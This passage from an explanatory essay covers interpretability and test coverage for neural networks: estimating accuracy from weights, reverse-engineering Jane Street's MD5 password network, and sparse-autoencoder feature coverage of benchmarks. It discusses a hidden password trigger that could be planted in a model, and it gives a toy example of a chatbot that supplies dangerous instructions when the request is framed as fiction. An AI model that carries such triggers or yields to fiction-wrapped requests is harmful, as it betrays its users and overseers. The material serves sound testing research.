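Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative). Neuron 7 uses this sum to compute how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 compute something more useful for the task, the maximum of the list with one recent number left out, minus the latest number. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

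The researchers extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. This shows one good way to do the task, but it doesn't show that the trained network works the same way. Most of the trained network's other eleven neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match most of its neurons to those in the hand-built network. Their descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complicated. The center therefore considers its explanation incomplete, since it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

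Sampling is hard to beat for a network this small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Those runs would typically estimate the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. The center has challenged other researchers to match sampling using only the weights, and it would regard success on most of its larger networks as a major breakthrough. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, entrants should test their method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

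Several readers of *AlgZoo* analysed the network and posted partial explanations. One found that a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers read so far explained 99.2% of the variation in four neurons. Another found that the network was always right when all the inputs except the two largest were zero, so its errors must depend on the other eight numbers. That reader also found that the outputs follow a spiral as the network reads the list, with the angle encoding a position. Somebody asked the reader to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights and not just observing them. The reader replied that it was close and posted further analysis, but no estimate. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on the same networks at the end of August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling as surprisingly difficult.

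### Estimates for wide networks with random weights

The center has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of ordinary layered networks with random weights over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

For a single neuron the answer is a textbook formula. If its total follows the standard bell curve, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random draws would typically miss this by 0.006. Deeper layers are harder, because their neurons depend on one another and their totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues handle this with cumulants, summary numbers for a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure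 departures from a bell curve. The method has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. Carry them through a layer's weights by multiplication.
3. Carry them through the ReLU with an approximate formula, cut off at a chosen order.
4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the average at the output.

For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling at equal computation by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. They were especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, which would usually contain no such event.

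These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code. A more serious limitation is that random weights keep the higher-order cumulants small, whereas training can make particular ones important. An algorithm for trained networks would need some advice about which cumulants to track. The center hopes to build up that advice step by step during training, but has not yet shown that this works.

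A public contest has tested how well such methods work on deep networks. Its first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). One entrant, jamesrahenry, concluded that careful sampling remained the best approach in that phase. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling. That entry ran each network on a fixed, evenly spread set of inputs, which is closer to clever sampling than to deduction. The best methods may be unpublished. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) mentions one participant who scanned 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a description.

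Those results fit Wu and colleagues' conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase. The second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. Their ratio was 1/64, so the second phase should have suited deduction much better.

### A network that hides a password

The second case began as a recruitment puzzle. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network took a short text as input and returned 0 for almost every input, including the example given, "vegetable dog". The designers built the network so that the usual method of following gradients back from the output could not find an exception.

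A student named Alex started with the last two layers. The weights were all whole numbers, so a person must have designed the network. The second-to-last layer held three copies of a list of 16 numbers, shifted by one from copy to copy, and the last layer combined them with weights of 1, −2 and 1. Together, the two layers apply the three-neuron check for 0xdeadbeef from the first section to each of 16 numbers. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if every number matches.

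Alex could now read the required numbers from the weights. What remained was to find a text that produced them, and for that he tried to solve the network like a system of equations:

- He wrote it as an integer linear program, with an extra whole-number variable recording whether each neuron was off. The solver ran without finishing.
- He simplified the network. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a value forward, so he merged them with their sources. He also merged duplicates and removed the ReLU wherever a total could never be negative. This reduced the network from about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.
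- He calculated the range of values that each neuron could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. It reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and then made no further progress.

Alex made the breakthrough by reasoning that the designers must have given the puzzle a solution. Since every kind of search had failed, he suspected a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Hash functions, the standard example, turn a text into a fixed-length number from which nobody can practically work backwards. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical cycles, which would fit a hash function that repeats the same operations. Alex ran his own texts through the network, computed several common hashes of each, and found that the second-to-last layer matched MD5, a widely known hash function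 with a 16-byte result.

He then noticed that it stopped matching when the text had more than 32 characters. Tracing the fault took two days. He had Google's Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program and matched its variables to neurons, block by block, until he found where the two diverged. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, stored as a series of bytes that each hold a value up to 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0, since 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network stored it as 384, 0, 0, 0, and the wrong value spread through every later layer.

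Alex hoped the fault would let him reverse the hash, but it did not. He wrote to Jane Street and learned that the designers had not known about the fault. They encouraged him to try again. Small hints in the puzzle suggested that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried the 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, but a longer list contained the answer.

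### What understanding gave the solver

Alex knew how the network worked before he had an input that triggered it. His analysis had reduced the question to finding text whose hash equals a given number, and nobody has a practical way to do that directly. The weights contain the hash, but getting from the hash to the words still takes a search, or a table somebody else has compiled by searching, even though *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (chrislernunes, 2026) describes recovering the hidden message directly from the weights.

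Other texts almost certainly trigger the network besides the one Alex found. There are about 10⁴⁴ texts of 31 characters that use only lowercase letters and spaces, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 values. If the values are spread evenly, about 700,000 of those texts trigger the network, and they have nothing in common except their hash. This is an extreme case of many unrelated inputs producing the same output. A complete mechanistic explanation of the network accounts for all of these texts but doesn't identify any of them.

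A neuron coverage report would at least have listed the final neuron as uncovered, because that neuron is off for every ordinary text. But the tester could read the condition for turning it on and still be unable to satisfy it, unlike in the 0xdeadbeef program, where reading the condition is enough.

The fault with long texts makes the stronger case for reverse engineering. Tests of the output would almost never have found it, because the network outputs 0 for a long text whether or not it computes the hash correctly. Alex found it by working out that the network was meant to compute MD5, then comparing the inside of the network with that specification. A single text of 48 characters was then enough to expose the error. He also knew from the explanation which inputs to try, since the error depended only on length.

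### Whether these networks are typical

One objection is that neither case resembles the networks people use. Jane Street's network was unusually easy in some ways. Its whole-number weights made it safe to merge neurons, its blocks repeated exactly, and it implemented a published algorithm that Alex could look up. Training isn't designed to produce any of these properties. The network was also unusually hard, because its designers chose a function that is hard to solve by search. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a password check like this one, since gradients provide no information about the password. Somebody could still plant one in a trained network, so the case matters for a tester who cannot trust the supplier. Wu and colleagues suspect that estimating the behaviour of such deliberately chosen networks will require information about how they were chosen.

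The networks that find the second-largest number in a list avoid part of the objection because training produced their weights. They are still tiny, and understanding a network with ten weights gives little reason to expect success with a billion. Failing to understand one with 432 weights is more informative, because large language models can also do this task. The center argues that anyone who wants to understand a large language model completely would practically have to understand these small networks first.

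That argument holds for complete understanding, and less clearly for useful estimates of accuracy. The cumulant method becomes more accurate as networks get wider and can be inaccurate on narrow ones. The center also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, because reusing the same weights at every step allows complicated structure to build up. A recurrent network with 16 neurons is narrow and reuses its weights, so it may be harder for its size than a wide layered network. Nobody has yet tested this by matching sampling on a wide, deep, trained network.

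A network is also easier to reverse engineer when its task has a short, familiar procedure. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (November 2026) gives exact solutions for minimal recurrent networks that add binary numbers. A researcher can look in the weights for the steps of addition, including carrying. Recognising a collapsed lung has no such procedure, so a tester would have nothing like MD5 to compare the network with.

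### Automating the work

Alex spent many days on one network, so the approach would need automation to be practical. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt called MIPS. MIPS trains a small recurrent network on a task, looks for a way to read the hidden neurons' outputs as whole numbers or bits, and searches for simple formulas that reproduce each step, producing a short Python program. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, wrote correct programs for 30 of the 62 when asked directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024) presents three methods with the same general aim, for networks too large to interpret by hand.

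Extracting a program from a network would let testers use the coverage criteria of ordinary software, because a program has statements and branches. The results would apply to the network only where it agrees with the program. For example, an MD5 program would have matched Jane Street's network on every text of up to 31 characters, but not on longer ones.

More recent attempts use AI agents, which plan and run experiments themselves. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system for Gemma-2 language models with two linked loops. In one, an agent proposes competing explanations for a feature and tests them on prompts designed to tell them apart. In the other, an agent generates sets of prompts and searches the activations for new features worth explaining. The system gives a partial account of a very large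 network, whereas the center wants a complete account of a small one.

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that general AI models already do interpretability research when instructed to, and argues that the main difficulty is now reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it, rather than running the experiments. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its results can be reproduced, and whether they generalise. An agent's explanation could pass all three checks and still cover only some of the network's behaviour, as the readers' accounts of the 432-weight network do. The center's challenge suggests a harder check for small networks, which is whether the explanation can predict the accuracy of many noisy copies from their weights before anyone runs them.

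## Coverage of features found inside large networks

Nobody has fully explained the 432-weight network, and a large language model has billions of weights. A tester of such a model can instead work from a partial account, by extracting a list of features from the model's activations and checking which of them the tests activate. The resulting coverage score depends on the quality of the list. Like neuron coverage, this criterion measures activity inside the model, but the features usually have readable labels, such as "Arabic text".

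### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons make poor parts because one neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the standard design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents a token as a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one value per feature, and its decoder rebuilds x from z:

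$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest values for each token. No one specifies the concepts in advance. After training, another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

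Suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "legal text" in the direction (1, 0), "French" in the direction (0, 1) and "French legal text" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and keeps only the largest result, so K = 1.

| Activation | Totals | Active feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
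| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | legal text, 2 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2, 1.6 | French, 2 | (0, 2) |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | French legal text, 5 | (3, 4) |

A test set containing only the first and third activations has a feature coverage of 67%. "French" counts as uncovered, although the third text is in French.

The score also depends on what counts as active. A feature might have the values 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0 on a text of five tokens. With a threshold of 1, it is active if judged by its highest value, 3, but inactive if judged by its average, 0.6.

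### Concepts that benchmarks leave out

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used features to look for gaps in benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models. They treat each feature as a concept. If $s_{c,i}$ is the average value of concept c per token of text i, and the dictionary has M concepts, the coverage of c in benchmark b is

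$$\chi(b,c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} \sum_{i \in b} s_{c',i}}.$$

A score of 1 means the concept is as active as the average concept in that benchmark. For a suite of benchmarks, the team averages each concept's scores and calls the concept missing if the result is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7% of the average concept's activity. It calls the lowest-scoring tenth of the remaining concepts underrepresented.

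The team applied the method to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The main suite had ten benchmarks on factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts (about 1%) were missing from the whole suite, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". One of the best-covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football.

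Every benchmark except one missed at least 30% of the concepts. Some gaps are expected, since a mathematics benchmark does not need to cover football. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts to be relevant to each benchmark. But some relevant concepts were also missing. For example, Social IQA, a benchmark about social situations, lacked "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody".

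The threshold for underrepresentation always includes a tenth of the concepts that are not missing, however balanced the suite is. Scores are also relative to the mean, so adding tests for one concept can lower another's score. If three concepts have total activations of 6, 3 and 0, their scores are 2, 1 and 0. New tests that raise the first total to 15 change the scores to 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second concept appears less covered although none of its tests were removed.

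Bohacek and colleagues also score a model on each concept by weighting its result on each question by the concept's activation. If a concept has an activation of 3 in a question the model gets right and 1 in a question it gets wrong, the score is 0.75. Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and checking palindromes. Like Arif and colleagues' accuracy measurements, this calculation does not depend on the homogeneity premise. But the team acknowledges that a low score may only mean that the concept occurs in difficult questions.

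### Generating training data for missing features

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, went further and generated data to fill the gaps, though for training a model rather than testing it. Their method has five steps:

1. Run a large reference collection of texts for the task through the model, and count a feature as active in a text if its highest value exceeds a threshold.
2. Have a language model choose the features relevant to the task. For detecting toxic requests, it kept a feature for questions about burglary and rejected one that fires on the word "According".
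3. List the relevant features that are active in the reference collection but not in the existing training data.
4. For each missing feature, generate a few texts from its label. Show the generator one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and ask for more.
5. Keep the new texts that activate the feature above the threshold.

The coverage score is the number of relevant features that the data activates, divided by the number that the reference collection activates. A feature that the reference collection doesn't activate therefore can't count as missing.

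The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the new texts and compared the results with those from seven other ways of generating data and from the full human-labelled data set.

| Task | Baseline | Best alternative | Feature-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (area under the precision–recall curve) | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
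| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length) | 1.8% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

On toxicity detection, feature coverage correlated strongly with performance (0.95), while standard measures of variety in wording, grammar and meaning correlated only weakly. Performance rose at every step when Li and colleagues fixed the number of new texts at 200 and raised the share of missing features covered from 30% to 100%, so more data does not fully explain the improvement.

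However, the gains depend on the settings. In a separate experiment on sharing generated data between models, the same Llama model reached 49.1% on toxicity detection, less than most of the alternatives achieved in the main comparison. The team also suggests, based on early results in mathematics and programming, that features from a single layer may be insufficient for complex reasoning. The most important limitation for a tester is that text useful for training a model may not expose a failure.

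### Whether the list is complete

A coverage score cannot show that features are missing from the list it is based on. *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet* describes an autoencoder with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The model recognised every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A tester using that list could omit the other boroughs without lowering the coverage score.

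Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, or whether there is a single correct list. Researchers therefore test autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Recovery can also depend heavily on settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 and 23.4% with K = 50. A tester cannot choose K by measuring recovery in a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

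Standard autoencoder benchmarks offer limited help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on activations built from 16,384 known features. Nearly all scored above 0.99 on one test of whether an autoencoder's features could identify a known feature, although the average similarity between their features and the known ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another benchmark, which measures whether removing features also removes a misleading association, ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35. Chanin then compared four similar autoencoder designs on a real language model, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the designs from random variation between and within training runs.

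A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two causes: an autoencoder may split a concept across several features, or a specialised feature may absorb a general one. The French legal text in the small example is a case of absorption. If a tester saw "French" on the list of missing features and collected more French contracts, the feature would still be listed as missing.

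### Whether retraining gives the same features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) repeated the training of sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights. It counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of eight others. Many unmatched features had clear meanings, so each dictionary omitted some meaningful features that another contained.

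Newer results, from a small model, are more favourable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But they compared only decoder directions, and their models and dictionaries differed from Paulo and Belrose's, so the 75% does not show that the earlier figures were too low.

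The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data already had reconstruction close to the reference's, so good reconstruction does not show that the features would stay the same with more data.

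Features can fail to recur even when two runs represent the same information. Suppose one run learns features along the three axes of a space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the space, but no feature in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2 seldom recurred individually but together occupied much the same part of the activation space in each run.

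Gaps in broad themes are therefore more trustworthy than gaps in single features. Bohacek and colleagues obtained similar themes for Llama when they used an autoencoder built for Gemma, but the individual concepts did not correspond exactly. A tester could also count only features that recur across several runs. The list would be more stable but would lose some rare features, which matters because test sets often lack rare kinds of input. In GPT-2, the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

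### Whether a feature responds to everything its label describes

People usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they miss similar texts that don't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts by giving a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asking it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

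Most features responded well to the new texts, but some with readable labels did not. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts apparently did not cause these failures. In a sample of texts that had failed to activate their feature, people judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

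A larger dictionary may include more concepts, but its features are less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. These averages exclude rare features and features that need a long context, which made up 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The sensitivity of the excluded features is unknown.

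Low sensitivity creates false gaps, where a benchmark includes a concept but never activates the feature for it. If a feature responds to a fifth of the relevant texts, a benchmark with ten such texts has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never activating it. A tester who wrote an eleventh text to fill the gap would probably not activate the feature either, and the method of Li and colleagues would discard that text even if it expressed the concept well.

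Tests of unusual inputs may be especially unreliable. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that an optimal feature list must satisfy. For example, no feature can be active only when one particular other feature is active. Real autoencoders met the conditions on their training data but failed them more often as the test data became less similar to it.

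### Features in combination

Even a complete, stable and sensitive list of features would share a weakness of neuron coverage, because tests can cover two features separately and miss a failure that requires both, as with the clown mistaken for a car. Suppose a chatbot has one feature for dangerous requests, h, and one for fiction, s, each either 0 or 1. It refuses when h − s is above ½. Testing it with a plain dangerous request and a request for a harmless story gives 100% coverage, and it handles both correctly. But if someone asks for the same dangerous instructions inside a story, h − s is 0 and the chatbot provides them.

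Covering pairs of features would catch this case but require much more test data. The GPT-2 autoencoders had 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs. With 64 features active on each token, one token can cover 2,016 pairs, so full coverage would take at least about 67,000 tokens. The real number would be far higher because common pairs recur constantly. Some pairs may also be impossible to cover.

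*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that a feature's causal role also depends on how later layers use it in a given context. The paper found that the features that account for the largest share of activation tend to be less interpretable and more redundant. A tester may therefore understand these features least.

### What an imperfect list can still do

Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by arguing that they are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to name than for acting on concepts already named. Simpler methods often work better for the second use. In one study they cite, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did not outperform those trained directly on the model's activations. Finding unnamed concepts would help with testing, because people can already list categories such as weather or language, and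 a feature list could suggest some they overlooked.

Even an imperfect feature can point to a real gap in a test set. A tester can check a suggested gap by reading the test set, so a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking. Bohacek and colleagues' method flagged compilation and computer security as underrepresented in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. The benchmark draws on twelve software projects, and none is a compiler or a security tool. This is good evidence that the method can find real gaps.

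Finding such gaps does not show that filling them would expose more failures than adding the same number of random tests. The closest positive evidence comes from image models. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents a tool that changes selected features of an image and reveals more failures than existing test generators. This supports using features to design tests, but the paper does not test whether targeting the features missing from a language model's benchmark is a good way to find failures.

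The missing experiment could follow the design of a study of ordinary code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) draws tests at random from a pool and checks whether each one raises coverage, stopping when the selection has the same coverage as the whole pool. It repeats this 100 times for each fault and criterion, then compares the faults found with the number of tests run.

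For a language model, researchers could start with an existing benchmark and a large pool of new questions with known answers. They would add questions that activate features the benchmark misses to one copy of it, and the same number of random questions to another. They could choose questions for a third copy using categories defined by people, and for a fourth using features with random directions. The fourth copy is important because random versions of autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, against 0.90 for trained ones. If random features found as many failures as learned ones, researchers could not credit the results to the learned features.

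The researchers would also need to count distinct causes of failure, check that the added questions were realistic, and repeat the experiment with retrained autoencoders. They would need a fairly large sample. If the model failed 10% of random questions and 12% of feature-guided ones, each group would need about 3,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
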